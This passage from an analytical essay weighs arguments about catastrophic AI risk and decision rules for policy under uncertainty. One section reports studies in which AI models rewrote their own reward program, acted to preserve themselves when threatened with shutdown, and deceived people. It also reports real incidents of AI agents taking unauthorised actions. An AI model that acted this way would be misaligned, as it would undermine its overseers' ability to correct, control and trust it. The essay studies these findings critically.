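MIRI's argument is about what happens if somebody builds superhuman AI, so a fair comparison leaves out Carlsmith's premises about whether people can and want to build it. His other four multiply to about 10 percent. To reach 90 percent, they would have to average about 97 percent each. Some of this gap comes from definitions, since MIRI has in mind a system that far surpasses humans at everything, and Carlsmith's need not. Most of the rest probably comes from the two premises he put at 40 percent, which correspond to the first two open questions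 in the Lawfare review. Carlsmith's numbers make it much easier to see where the two positions differ, though they do not settle the dispute.

### Gradual loss of influence

People could also lose control without any AI system turning against them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people. In the United States, workers receive about 60 percent of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. Workers can strike, and their spending determines what is worth producing. If AI did most work better and more cheaply, people would lose both kinds of influence. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens, and companies that grew rich from AI could use their wealth to shape the law. Firms that insisted on human decisions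 would lose out to competitors that let AI decide.

In the milder of two results that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay rich but no longer decide what the economy is for. In the more severe one, people can't afford land, energy or even food. Kulveit and colleagues regard even the milder result as an enormous loss of human potential, a value judgment that someone who cares mainly about comfort and health could reject.

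In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover, from an "accumulative" one, in which smaller harms such as manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and unemployment weaken society until it collapses from a shock it could once have survived. She illustrates the accumulative kind with a scenario, not a forecast, in which automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of pre-2025 jobs by 2040. Her graph of the two kinds of catastrophe has no units of time, and she leaves it to others to work out where the critical thresholds lie, so even a reader who accepts her whole argument cannot tell, even roughly, how far away collapse is.

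The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these scenarios include feedback that makes things worse but leave out feedback that would slow this down. He expects people to resist. They respond to what they think AI will do as well as to what it does, just as depositors who expect a sound bank to fail can make it fail. Major social conflict could therefore begin before the technology people fear exists.

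Jedlička is right that the outcome depends on resistance, but he overstates how far the others ignore it. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and organise, but think this would be hard because economic, political and cultural pressures reinforce one another. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries along the way. Neither shows that the pressures would be stronger than the resistance, and Jedlička, who calls the scenarios unlikely without giving an estimate, doesn't show the opposite. Together they describe opposing forces, but the outcome depends on how strong each force is.

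### Long chains and several routes

A common complaint about such arguments is that they have too many steps. Each step sounds plausible, so the conclusion does too, even when the steps are unlikely to all hold. If each of six steps has an 80 percent chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance that all six hold is only 26 percent.

Carlsmith warns that assigning a probability to each premise can also make the total too low. People may hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so every extra premise lowers the total. They may also underestimate how much the truth of the earlier premises would change their view of the later ones, as Silver apparently did with Trump's nomination. As a partial check, Carlsmith rewrote his argument with three premises and again got about 5 percent, though by then he was used to the original version. Shortening an argument does not solve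 the problem, because a single sentence such as "AI will disempower humanity" can depend on just as many unstated steps.

Defenders of the arguments can also reply that catastrophe doesn't depend on any one chain. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that people who find a rogue AI implausible are wrong to dismiss the whole danger, because AI could also make it easier for humans to create dangerous technologies. A gradual loss of human influence would be another route to catastrophe. Carlsmith calls his estimate a lower bound because systems that seek power could cause a catastrophe even if one of his premises is false.

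How much additional routes to catastrophe raise the total probability depends on how the routes are related. Suppose there are three, each with a probability of 5 percent. The chance that at least one leads to catastrophe is 15 percent if no two can happen together, about 14 percent if they are independent, and only 5 percent if the same circumstances would bring about all three. The routes in this debate overlap, since they all require AI to become very capable and society to respond badly.

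Having several routes also makes it harder to choose a policy. Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent a gradual loss of human influence, and Nielsen believes that much alignment work brings dangerous capabilities closer. A longer list of routes strengthens the factual premise that something could go wrong, but it also makes it less likely that any one measure would prevent it.

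### From a possible danger to a priority

Structural arguments can establish that a danger is possible by describing a way it could happen that breaks no known law of nature and needs no wild coincidence. They can also establish whether a factor raises or lowers risk. Other things being equal, a developer who fears losing to a competitor will spend less time on tests. Structural arguments can support some comparisons as well. Kolt and colleagues expect an AI that works in a closed environment to pose less severe risks than one connected to many other systems. A regulator with few inspectors could use this comparison to decide which systems to inspect first, without knowing how often either kind fails.

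Many of the arguments are best read as conditional claims. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini state the power-seeking argument as the claim that, under certain assumptions, advanced AI systems are likely to seek power in dangerous ways. A conditional claim can guide policy because it shows which conditions to check. If the danger depends on developers being unable to verify a system's goals, a government can require that verification before it permits the system's use.

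Structural arguments don't show how large or how urgent the danger is. Judging its size requires estimating how strong the opposing forces are, and the condition "other things being equal" excludes that comparison. MIRI would be moderately surprised if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away, but it bases this on recent progress in AI, not on the argument about goals. Structural arguments also can't rank AI against pandemics or nuclear war, because people can make such arguments about those dangers too. Some would answer that the possible loss is large enough to settle the ranking anyway, but this depends on how much weight extreme outcomes and the far future deserve.

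### What observation has added

Researchers have begun to test some of the premises on real systems. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restated Carlsmith's premises as more specific claims, for instance that some systems will know whether they are in training or in use. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI escape human control. Three of the researchers independently judged whether each study measured what it claimed to, whether it covered the property fully, and whether its findings applied outside the laboratory.

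Uuk and colleagues rated six of the eight properties "weakly plausible": acting autonomously, pursuing unintended goals, persuading people, cheating to gain rewards, resisting shutdown, and deceiving people strategically. The two studies of whether systems can copy themselves and survive independently contradicted each other. On balance, the evidence counted against situational awareness, a system's ability to know and use facts about itself and its circumstances. "Weakly plausible" describes the quality and direction of the evidence and is not a probability. The researchers also declined to combine the eight grades into one for loss of control, because nobody has a tested model of how the properties would work together.

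The experiments show why the grades are low. In one of the studies that Uuk and colleagues reviewed, Denison and colleagues trained models on tasks that became steadily easier to cheat on. Some models then rewrote the program that calculated their own reward, without being taught to. They did so in fewer than 1 percent of cases, but further training did not eliminate the behaviour. Lynch and colleagues threatened 16 models with shutdown in invented crises, and some acted to preserve themselves. However, the scenarios left harmful action as the only way for a model to keep pursuing its goal, so the models may simply have been solving the problem they were given.

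The grades also depend on how strict the graders are. Uuk and colleagues say that stricter graders would call most of the properties speculative, while more generous ones could call autonomous action and strategic deception highly plausible. Their search for studies ended in August 2025, so the results come from systems that are now out of date. They also chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking results.

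Uuk and colleagues say that their findings do not disconfirm the theoretical arguments, because the dangerous behaviour may appear only in more capable systems. This is correct, but if tests on today's systems are too poor a guide to future ones to count against the arguments, then cheating or deception in those tests cannot be strong evidence for the arguments either.

No study in the review scored well on whether its results would apply outside the laboratory. AI companies partly filled this gap in 2026, when they disclosed several cases of AI agents taking unauthorised actions, some of which, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, affected real organisations. These cases give some support to Carlsmith's premise that systems will seek power in unintended ways. However, a system can break a rule to finish a task without wanting lasting power, and Carlsmith had in mind damage of more than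 $1 trillion. The cases provide almost no evidence for or against his premise about a permanent loss of power.

The incidents are mixed evidence for the argument from irreversibility. People discovered them and could learn from them, as Carlsmith hoped. But people can only disclose incidents they notice, so the disclosed cases can't show how often incidents go unnoticed. They also don't show whether the hazard is growing. A rising number of incidents could mean that systems are becoming more dangerous, that companies are using many more of them, or that companies are reporting more honestly.

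Neither the experiments nor the incidents test the argument about a gradual loss of influence. Uuk and colleagues deliberately excluded cases in which people hand over decisions to AI because they trust it or fear falling behind. Evidence about those cases would have to come from economic and political records. A lasting fall in workers' share of income would be one sign. Kulveit and colleagues report that this share has stayed close to 60 percent in the United States for more than a century.

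## Is there anything between one probability and none?

A government that distrusts every published probability of AI catastrophe still has to choose a policy, even if it chooses to leave things as they are. Some economists and lawyers think that any choice it makes implies a probability, whether or not it admits this. When Milton Friedman rejected Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty, he wrote that we may treat people "as if they assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable event".

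The lawyer Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, applies this idea to government. People who say that nobody can put a probability on a terrorist attack on the New York subway tomorrow still take the train to work, which they wouldn't do if they thought an attack at all likely. Just as a pedestrian at a crossing must either walk or wait, officials must either act on a new technology or not, and doing nothing is a bet that the costs of acting would exceed the benefits. Phillips-Robins concludes that deep uncertainty is an incoherent concept in practical policymaking and no obstacle to benefit-cost analysis. But when the result of that analysis depends on a tiny, uncertain probability of an enormous loss, he would also require officials to make a convincing case in words.

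### What a choice reveals

Choices reveal less about probabilities than this argument suggests. In the first two situations in the payoff table, AI is either safe without safeguards or safe only with them. If these are the only possibilities, a government that adopts safeguards because of their expected value must think the chance that they are necessary is above about 0.9 percent, where the two policies break even. It would adopt them whether it put that chance at 1 percent or 90 percent. Likewise, the subway passenger reveals only that she puts the chance of an attack below some level. To infer a single number, an observer would need to see many choices that were consistent with one another.

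The Dutch book argument, which goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, is meant to prove that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, someone has a 51 percent degree of belief that a statement is true and a 51 percent degree of belief that it is false. She will therefore pay 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it is true, and another 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it is false. Exactly one ticket will pay, so she has spent $1.02 to get $1. She can avoid such losses only if her prices obey the laws of probability.

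The argument assumes that she has a price at which she would take either side of the bet. The economist John Kay rejected this assumption in 2020. He thinks rational people decline to bet on most things, partly because whoever offers a bet is likely to know more about it than they do.

Someone can bet without having a single probability and still be safe from a Dutch book. Suppose she would pay up to 0.1 cents for a ticket worth $1 if AI safeguards prove necessary, but would sell it only for 25 cents or more. For a ticket worth $1 if they prove unnecessary, she would pay up to 75 cents and would sell only for 99.9 cents or more. If she buys both tickets, she pays at most 75.1 cents for a certain dollar. If she sells both, she receives at least $1.249 and pays out a dollar. She refuses to trade at prices between those at which she would buy and sell.

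Phillips-Robins accepts that people can refuse bets, but replies that policymakers can't refuse to choose, and that if they choose wrong, "reality will make a book against them". But that loss differs from a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that loses in every possible situation and so exposes a fault in the bettor's reasoning. A government that rejects safeguards and later turns out to have needed them loses in one situation but would have gained in another. This could also happen to a government whose probabilities were perfectly consistent. Officials who have to choose need some method of choosing, but it remains open whether that method has to start from one probability.

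The political theorist Jon Elster asked whether anyone would act on a political scientist's probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000. Phillips-Robins answers that officials should improve bad estimates rather than abandon them, since the rules of thumb that would replace them suffer from the same human biases. This is good advice when more work leads to better estimates. But in the forecasting tournament on existential risk, months of paid argument barely changed the participants' forecasts, so officials may have to make decisions about AI before they have better estimates.

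### Ellsberg's urn

Friedman's claim is also about how people behave, and a simple puzzle casts doubt on it. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described situations in which many reasonable people make choices that fit no set of probabilities. In the best-known one, an urn contains 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. People choose between two bets on one draw, and then between two more:

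- a prize if the marble is red, or the same prize if it is blue;
- a prize if the marble is not blue, or the same prize if it is not red.

Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and on "not red" than on "not blue". Let *r*, *b* and *y* be the probabilities they give to red, blue and yellow. Choosing red over blue implies that *r* is greater than *b*. Choosing "not red" over "not blue" implies that *b* + *y* is greater than *r* + *y*, so *b* must be greater than *r*. No probabilities satisfy both conditions. Yet Ellsberg found the choices deliberate and orderly. Leonard Savage, the statistician whose axioms of rational choice these bets violate, also made choices of this kind when Ellsberg tested him.

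The pattern makes sense if people prefer chances they know. The chance of red is exactly one third, while the chance of blue could be anything from zero to two thirds. The chance of "not red" is exactly two thirds, while the chance of "not blue" could be anything from one third to one.

People who believe in single probabilities can still call these choices a mistake. The second pair of bets is the first pair with yellow added as a winning colour to both, and it is hard to see why that should reverse anyone's preference. The pattern also has less flattering explanations. Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggest that people suspect the odds have been rigged against them, a sensible habit in everyday life that they carry into the experiment. *Ambiguity aversion and comparative ignorance* (Fox and Tversky, 1995) found that the dislike of unknown chances seems to disappear when people judge a bet on its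 own rather than beside one with better-known chances.

Ellsberg's puzzle is therefore strong evidence that Friedman's claim doesn't describe everyone, but it doesn't show that governments should copy the people who choose this way. If Fox and Tversky's finding applies to officials, they might like an AI safety measure less when they compare it with flood defences than when they consider it alone, even though the measure is the same.

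### A range of probabilities

An imprecise probability is a range or set of probabilities used when the evidence doesn't single one out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares it to a committee inside one person's head. Each member has a precise probability that fits the evidence, and the person believes only what all the members agree on.

A person who must give a single probability of heads will probably say 50 percent both for a coin that has come up heads in about half of a hundred tosses and for a coin that may be biased and has never been tossed. If she can give a range, she can say 50 percent for the familiar coin and anything from 0 to 100 percent for the other. Defenders of single probabilities reply that their approach can also represent the difference, because one more toss would hardly change her estimate for the familiar coin but would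 change her estimate for the other a good deal. This explains how she should revise her estimates after more tosses, but it doesn't give her a reason to prefer a bet on the familiar coin today, which many people think she has.

The first two situations in the payoff table can show how a range affects a policy decision. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together sceptics, whose initial median estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe was 0.1 percent, and concerned experts, whose initial median was 25 percent. The chance that safeguards are necessary, *p*, is a different quantity, but for illustration these figures can serve as the ends of its range. Having no special rules has an expected value of 100 − 1,100*p*, and safeguards have an expected value of 90 − 10*p*. A halt is worth 20 either way.

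| Chance that safeguards are necessary | No special rules | Conditional safeguards | Long halt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 98.9 | 90.0 | 20 |
| 1% | 89.0 | 89.9 | 20 |
| 25% | −175.0 | 87.5 | 20 |

Safeguards do better than a halt in both situations, so they beat it across the whole range, and no probability is needed to show this. The result also depends on leaving out the situation in which only a halt suffices. If that situation had a probability of a little over 6 percent, and the halt itself carried no danger, the halt would do better than safeguards.

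The range doesn't settle the choice between safeguards and no special rules. Having no special rules is about 9 units better at the low end and about 262 units worse at the high end. The larger difference at the high end isn't enough to favor safeguards, because a range doesn't specify how much weight to put on each end.

Being undecided in this way differs from being indifferent. If two options were exactly equal, any small improvement to one would make it the better choice. Here, making safeguards one unit cheaper would leave the imaginary committee as divided as before.

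New evidence could settle the choice of policy even if experts still disagree about the probability. Suppose a test on an AI system gives a result that is ten times as likely if safeguards are necessary as if they are not. Updating by Bayes' theorem moves the low end of the range from 0.1 to about 1 percent and the high end from 25 to about 77 percent. The range is now much wider, but every probability in it is above 0.9 percent and so favours safeguards. A government therefore need not wait for experts to agree if their estimates all fall on the same side of the point where the better policy changes.

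A government that started with a range from 0 to 100 percent could never narrow it this way. People who were certain that safeguards are unnecessary, or certain that they are necessary, would stay certain after any test, and others would still hold every view in between. A useful range must exclude some probabilities, and critics can then dispute its limits. The 0.1 percent in the example is only the sceptics' median, so some of them would go lower, while MIRI's leaders would put the upper limit far above 25 percent. Using a range instead of a single estimate helps only if the policy depends less on the range's limits than it did on the estimate.

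### Belief and plausibility

A range shows how uncertain a probability is, but not how much evidence there is for and against. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) proposes measuring the two separately. The brief, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, applies an existing method called Dempster–Shafer theory to AI.

Lohn's example is a six-sided die of which you have seen three faces, one with a star and two blank. "Belief" measures the evidence for an outcome, so your belief in a star is 1/6, because you are sure of only one star. "Plausibility" is whatever remains after subtracting the evidence against the outcome, so the plausibility of a star is 4/6, because you are sure that two faces don't have one. If you had to give a single probability, you might go by the faces you have seen and answer 1/3. The gap between belief and plausibility is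 due to ignorance, in this case of the three unseen faces.

Lohn writes this as a triplet of numbers that add up to 1: certainty that the outcome will occur, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. The die's triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. For AI, an expert would divide her judgment between evidence for a catastrophe, evidence against it, and what she doesn't know.

The same probability can then stand for very different states of knowledge. The concerned experts' 25 percent could mean [0.25, 0.75, 0], where they know all they need to know and the evidence is three to one against catastrophe. It could also mean [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], where they know almost nothing and the little evidence they have is again three to one against. The plausibility of catastrophe is 0.25 in the first case and 0.997 in the second. A politician might prepare for a known danger in the first case and pay for research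 in the second.

Two groups with very different probabilities could agree on the evidence for catastrophe. In Lohn's hypothetical example, the sceptics hold [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned experts hold [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. Their probabilities would be 0.1 percent and 25 percent, but they would have the same belief in catastrophe and disagree only about the case against it and how much they don't know. Lohn infers from the reasons the groups gave that they probably did differ over the evidence for catastrophe, but nobody can say by how much without asking them more questions.

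These examples depend on how Lohn turns a triplet into a probability. He divides the certainty for an outcome by the sum of the certainty for and the certainty against, and leaves ignorance out. Splitting the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes would turn [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] into about 50 percent instead of 25. Lohn's formula also gives strange results when all the evidence points one way. A triplet of [0.001, 0, 0.999], which represents very little evidence for catastrophe and none against it, becomes a probability of 100 percent. The triplets are therefore more informative when experts give them directly than when an analyst tries to infer them from a probability.

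Even then, belief and plausibility are guesses. Lohn concedes that they, like probability, are attempts "to quantify the unknowable", and that experts have had less practice at estimating them. He hopes that judging an expert's reliability may be easier than judging whether the expert's claim is true, as it can be with witnesses in court. But he cares less about accuracy than about getting policymakers to keep asking for probabilities and to also ask how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will occur, and how strong the evidence is that one won't.

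Those questions take little effort, but the answers need to be interpreted carefully. Lohn expects that ignorance about AI may produce alarmingly high plausibility figures and lead to more aggressive policy. Yet any danger that nobody has studied will have a plausibility close to 1, including the danger that a halt to AI would end in disaster. A high plausibility is a reason to look for evidence against the danger, but a government can't use it to decide which of two poorly understood dangers to fear more.

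### Combining experts who disagree

A government usually consults more than one expert, and how it combines their answers can matter as much as the answers themselves. Lohn imagines two experts, one 15 percent certain of catastrophe and the other 20 percent. If both treat the remainder as evidence against catastrophe, their assessments are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0].

Both rules he compares start by multiplying the two experts' numbers. Their agreement on catastrophe is 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03, and their agreement on no catastrophe is 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. The remaining 0.29 is conflict, where one expert's evidence for catastrophe is paired with the other's evidence against it. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the other two values to sum to 1, giving [0.042, 0.958, 0] for catastrophe, no catastrophe and ignorance. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, giving [0.03,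 0.68, 0.29].

Lohn repeats the calculation under two other assumptions. In the first, the experts have no evidence against catastrophe, so whatever isn't evidence for it counts as ignorance. In the second, an analyst considers each expert only 30 percent reliable, so the analyst multiplies their evidence for and against catastrophe by 0.3 and counts the rest as ignorance.

| What the experts' remaining doubt means | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
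|---|---|---:|---:|
| Evidence against catastrophe | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Evidence against catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| Mostly ignorance (experts 30% reliable) | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Mostly ignorance (experts 30% reliable) | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |

The same two answers can produce a belief in catastrophe of 3 percent or 32 percent. Most of that difference comes from what the experts meant by their doubt, and an interviewer could ask them what they meant. The choice of rule matters most when confident experts contradict each other, and asking them more questions won't settle which rule to use.

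Dempster's rule gives a probability well below either expert's because it assumes that their evidence is independent, and two independent reasons to think AI is safe are stronger than one. If both experts have read the same articles, the rule counts those articles twice. Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling for such cases, which works roughly like averaging and would give a combined estimate of about 17 percent here.

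The choice of rule can change the policy. Suppose that two experts each put the chance that safeguards are necessary at 2 percent and assign nothing to ignorance. Each estimate alone would favour safeguards in the example, since it is above 0.9 percent. Dempster's rule combines the estimates into about 0.04 percent, which favours having no special rules. Yager's rule gives a belief of 0.04 percent and a plausibility of about 4 percent, which leaves the choice open if one reads these figures as the ends of a range, though Lohn warns that this reading can fail when evidence conflicts. Pooling gives 2 percent, which favours safeguards. It would be odd to reject safeguards after combining the estimates of two experts who each support them, unless the experts had separate evidence that AI was safe. Most AI experts have read much the same arguments and experiments, so pooling is probably the better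 default.

### When the range leaves the choice open

Some philosophers think that a method which can end in "undecided" is defective, and Adam Elga devised a well-known example to support this view. Someone offers you two bets, one after the other, on the same toss of a coin that may be biased to any degree. Bet A loses 10 if the coin lands heads and wins 15 if it lands tails. Bet B wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. If your probability for heads ranges from 0 to 100 percent, each bet has an expected value anywhere from −10 to 15, so it seems permissible to refuse A and then B. But taking both would have earned you 5 whichever way the coin landed.

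A government could make the same mistake by considering safety measures one at a time. It might reject one measure that helps only if AI advances quickly and another that helps only if AI advances slowly, even though having both would be worthwhile however fast AI advances. It can avoid this by judging the measures together.

Elga originally concluded that no rule for choosing with imprecise probabilities could forbid refusing both bets. Other philosophers found one that does, and he acknowledged it in a correction, though critics of that rule say it leads to bad choices in other cases. The remaining disagreement is over whether being undecided is a fault. If the evidence favours neither safeguards nor their absence, a method that shows this is working properly. But a government can't stop there, because it has no safeguards in place while it remains undecided.

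## Which decision rules work without probabilities?

A government whose experts can't agree on a probability can still ask what each policy would lead to in each situation it thinks possible. Some decision rules use only that information. Three of them, maximin, minimax regret and α-maxmin, come up often in debates about precaution and can give very different answers when applied to the payoff table. The table has four situations: AI is safe anyway, safeguards suffice, only a halt suffices, or the halt is itself disastrous.

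### Maximin

Under maximin, the government picks the option whose worst possible result is least bad. Suppose it considers only the first two situations, in which AI is safe anyway or safeguards suffice. The worst result is −1000 with no special rules, 80 with conditional safeguards and 20 with a long halt, so the government adopts safeguards.

Suppose the government then accepts that safeguards might fail and that only a halt would work. The worst result with safeguards drops to −1000, so the government switches to the halt, which still guarantees 20. If it also accepts that the halt could end in disaster, every option has a worst result of −1000, and maximin ranks them equally.

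Despite that tie, safeguards do better than no special rules in the situation where safeguards suffice. A common repair is to break ties by comparing the second-worst results, which are −1000 with no special rules, 80 with safeguards and 20 with a halt. Safeguards then win. But the choice now depends on how finely the government divides up the possibilities. If it lists two separate ways safeguards could fail, safeguards have two results of −1000 and the halt wins, although nothing about AI has changed.

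### Minimax regret

Under minimax regret, the government picks the option whose largest regret across situations is smallest. An option's regret in a situation is the best result available there minus the option's own result.

| Regret in each situation | No special rules | Conditional safeguards | Long halt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI is safe anyway | 0 | 10 | 80 |
| Safeguards suffice | 1,080 | 0 | 60 |
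| Only a halt suffices | 1,020 | 1,020 | 0 |
| The halt is itself disastrous | 0 | 10 | 1,100 |

If only the first two situations are possible, the largest regret is 1,080 with no special rules, 10 with safeguards and 80 with a halt, so the government adopts safeguards. If safeguards might also fail, the largest regret with safeguards rises to 1,020 and the government chooses the halt. With all four situations, the largest regret with a halt rises to 1,100 and the government returns to safeguards.

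The last result is weaker than it looks. Every option now ends in catastrophe in at least one situation, so the size of the catastrophe cancels out of the comparison. If a catastrophe counted as −1,000,000, the largest regrets would be 1,000,080, 1,000,020 and 1,000,100, and the options would rank as before. Safeguards win only because the best alternative is a halt worth 20 when safeguards fail, but a result worth 100 when a halt goes wrong. It seems strange for such modest differences to decide a choice among three options that could each end in catastrophe.

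Maximin and minimax regret can also identify different options as the cautious one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes an example by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson in which a lake seems to be dying and officials could treat it with iron acetate. One scientific opinion is that the treatment will save the lake, another is that the lake will recover anyway, and a third is that it will die either way. The death of the lake counts as −12, and harm to animals that drink the treated water as −5. The worst result is −17 with treatment, if the lake dies and animals are harmed, and −12 without it, so maximin leads to no treatment. But the largest regret is 5 with treatment and 7 without it, so minimax regret leads to treatment.

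Hansson thinks maximin gives the precautionary answer, because taking precautions means avoiding the worst cases. The economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to the benefits a society gives up. They also show that minimax regret can favour a measure that may not work, provided the harm from going without it is large enough. Like the lake treatment, many AI safety measures have a definite cost and may not prevent the disaster.

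### α-maxmin

Under α-maxmin, the government weights each option's worst result by α and its best result by 1 − α, adds the two, and picks the option with the highest total. If α is 1, this is the same as maximin.

With the first two situations, having no special rules scores 100 − 1,100α, safeguards score 90 − 10α, and a halt scores 20. Safeguards score highest once α exceeds about 0.9 percent. This is the same as the probability above which safeguards had the higher expected value, because safeguards and no special rules both have their worst result in the same situation. Giving that result a weight of α is therefore the same arithmetic as giving the situation a probability of α.

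If safeguards might also fail, their score falls to 90 − 1,090α, which is lower than the score for no special rules whenever α is below 100 percent. The government then chooses no special rules if α is below about 7.3 percent and a halt if it is above. When all four situations are considered, the halt scores only 20 − 1,020α. Having no special rules then scores highest at every α below 100 percent, so even an official who put 99 percent of the weight on the worst case would choose no special rules for a technology that might destroy humanity.

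Under a decision rule that counts only the best and worst results, safeguards get no credit for preventing a catastrophe in one situation if they fail to prevent one in another.

The legal scholar Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, nevertheless sees several advantages in α-maxmin for catastrophic risks that regulators can't quantify. He considers maximin a blunt tool when precautions are expensive or mean giving up large opportunities. With α-maxmin, officials have to identify the best and worst outcomes plausible enough to consider, and decide how optimistic or pessimistic to be in balancing them. Farber argues that politicians and the public can understand these choices, that the calculation takes only simple arithmetic, and that elected or appointed officials make the value judgments that technical analysis would otherwise conceal. He calls the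 result the "α-precautionary principle" because it guards against losing the best case as well as suffering the worst.

Farber applies the rule to competing models, each of which gives an expected result, rather than to single outcomes, so it can be used when experts offer a range of probabilities. In the earlier example, a range of 0.1 to 25 percent for the chance that safeguards are necessary didn't settle whether to adopt them. If the government applies α-maxmin to the expected values at the two ends of the range, the rule favors safeguards once α exceeds about 3.3 percent, so even a fairly optimistic government would adopt them. If the range ended at 2 percent instead, α would have to exceed about 43 percent.

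Farber also describes a variant that adds the expected value of the better-understood intermediate outcomes, those between the best and worst cases. This variant could count the catastrophes that safeguards prevent as a benefit, but officials would need probabilities for the intermediate outcomes. Farber treats all of these methods as tools for clarifying a decision and doesn't claim that any one of them is right for every case.

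### Which situations belong in the table?

Every rule changes its recommendation as the government admits more situations.

| Situations the government admits | Maximin | Minimax regret | α-maxmin |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is safe anyway, or safeguards suffice | Safeguards | Safeguards | Safeguards if α is above 0.9%, otherwise no special rules |
| The same, or only a halt suffices | Halt | Halt | Halt if α is above 7.3%, otherwise no special rules |
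| All four | Tie | Safeguards | No special rules |

Adding a situation with a probability of one in a billion would hardly change an expected-value calculation, but under maximin it can decide the policy. A situation left out of the table has no effect under maximin, however probable it is. The choice of situations therefore largely replaces probabilities in determining the policy. Someone who wants a halt can get one by insisting that safeguards might fail, and an opponent can block it by insisting that the halt might go wrong.

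Officials might try to avoid this problem by treating all the situations as equally likely and choosing the option with the highest expected value. The philosopher Greg Bognar argues that maximin is redundant because this method leads to the same choices wherever maximin is plausible. In the table, the method gives the same result as maximin when only the first two or the first three situations are considered. With all four, the averages are −450 for no special rules, −185 for safeguards and −235 for a halt, so the method selects safeguards, while maximin produces a tie.

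But the result of assuming equal probabilities depends on how officials divide up the possibilities, as it does with the tie-breaking version of maximin. If they again list two separate ways for safeguards to fail and give each of the five situations a probability of 20 percent, the average for safeguards falls to −348 and the average for the halt rises to −184. Officials who don't know how likely the situations are also have no reason to think they are equally likely, and the legal scholar Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, calls the assumption essentially arbitrary.

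### Precautionary principles

Governments already have a tradition of acting before they have proof of harm, and the precautionary principle is a family of principles that permit or require them to do so. Under a well-known version, which the United Nations adopted in the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. In 1998 about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote a stronger version at the Wingspread conference. Under it, governments should take precautions even if science hasn't fully established cause and effect, and whoever proposes the dangerous activity bears the burden of proof.

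A legislature could accept the Rio version and still reject every proposed AI restriction as not cost-effective. The Wingspread version would require it to take precautions, but the legislature would still need to decide which ones, and how serious and how plausible a threat must be to warrant them.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to make the principle more precise in 2006 by limiting maximin to the cases where it seems reasonable. In an example that Sunstein quotes, you can choose an option that will either bring you $100 or get you shot, or one that will bring you either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea how likely each outcome is, the second option looks like the sensible choice. Gardiner took three conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls, who used maximin in his theory of justice, and added a requirement that the dangers be realistic:

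- Nobody can give reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- The people deciding care little about what they might gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
- Only credible threats count.

In the payoff table, these conditions support safeguards much better than a halt. If AI is either safe anyway or safe with safeguards, then safeguards guarantee 80, and another option could add at most 20. A government could reasonably care little about that gain when pursuing it might lead to catastrophe. If it is possible that only a halt would suffice, a halt guarantees 20, but choosing it means giving up as much as 80. A patient whose disease AI research might cure has good reason to care about that loss. If the halt could also be disastrous, maximin cannot guarantee an acceptable outcome, because no option does.

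Gardiner thought that climate change met his conditions because the cost of stabilising emissions is large but manageable. Sunstein finds it implausible that people could care so little about this cost, since very aggressive cuts would probably make energy much more expensive and increase poverty. He argues similarly that removing AI's worst cases would sacrifice extraordinary gains in wealth, health and safety. He adds that two examples from the earlier literature, genetically modified crops and nuclear power, now look badly dated. Intelligent people thought those dangers were realistic enough to justify maximin, so judgments about which threats are credible can be wrong.

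Sunstein's own position has developed over time. He was a leading critic of the precautionary principle, but Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, proposed a version limited to catastrophic harm. Farber distinguishes three levels of strictness in Sunstein's proposals:

- Regulators must at least consider catastrophes that are very unlikely.
- They should pay for a margin of safety, as people do when they buy insurance, with the size of the margin depending on its price.
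- Sometimes they should identify the worst case and try to eliminate it.

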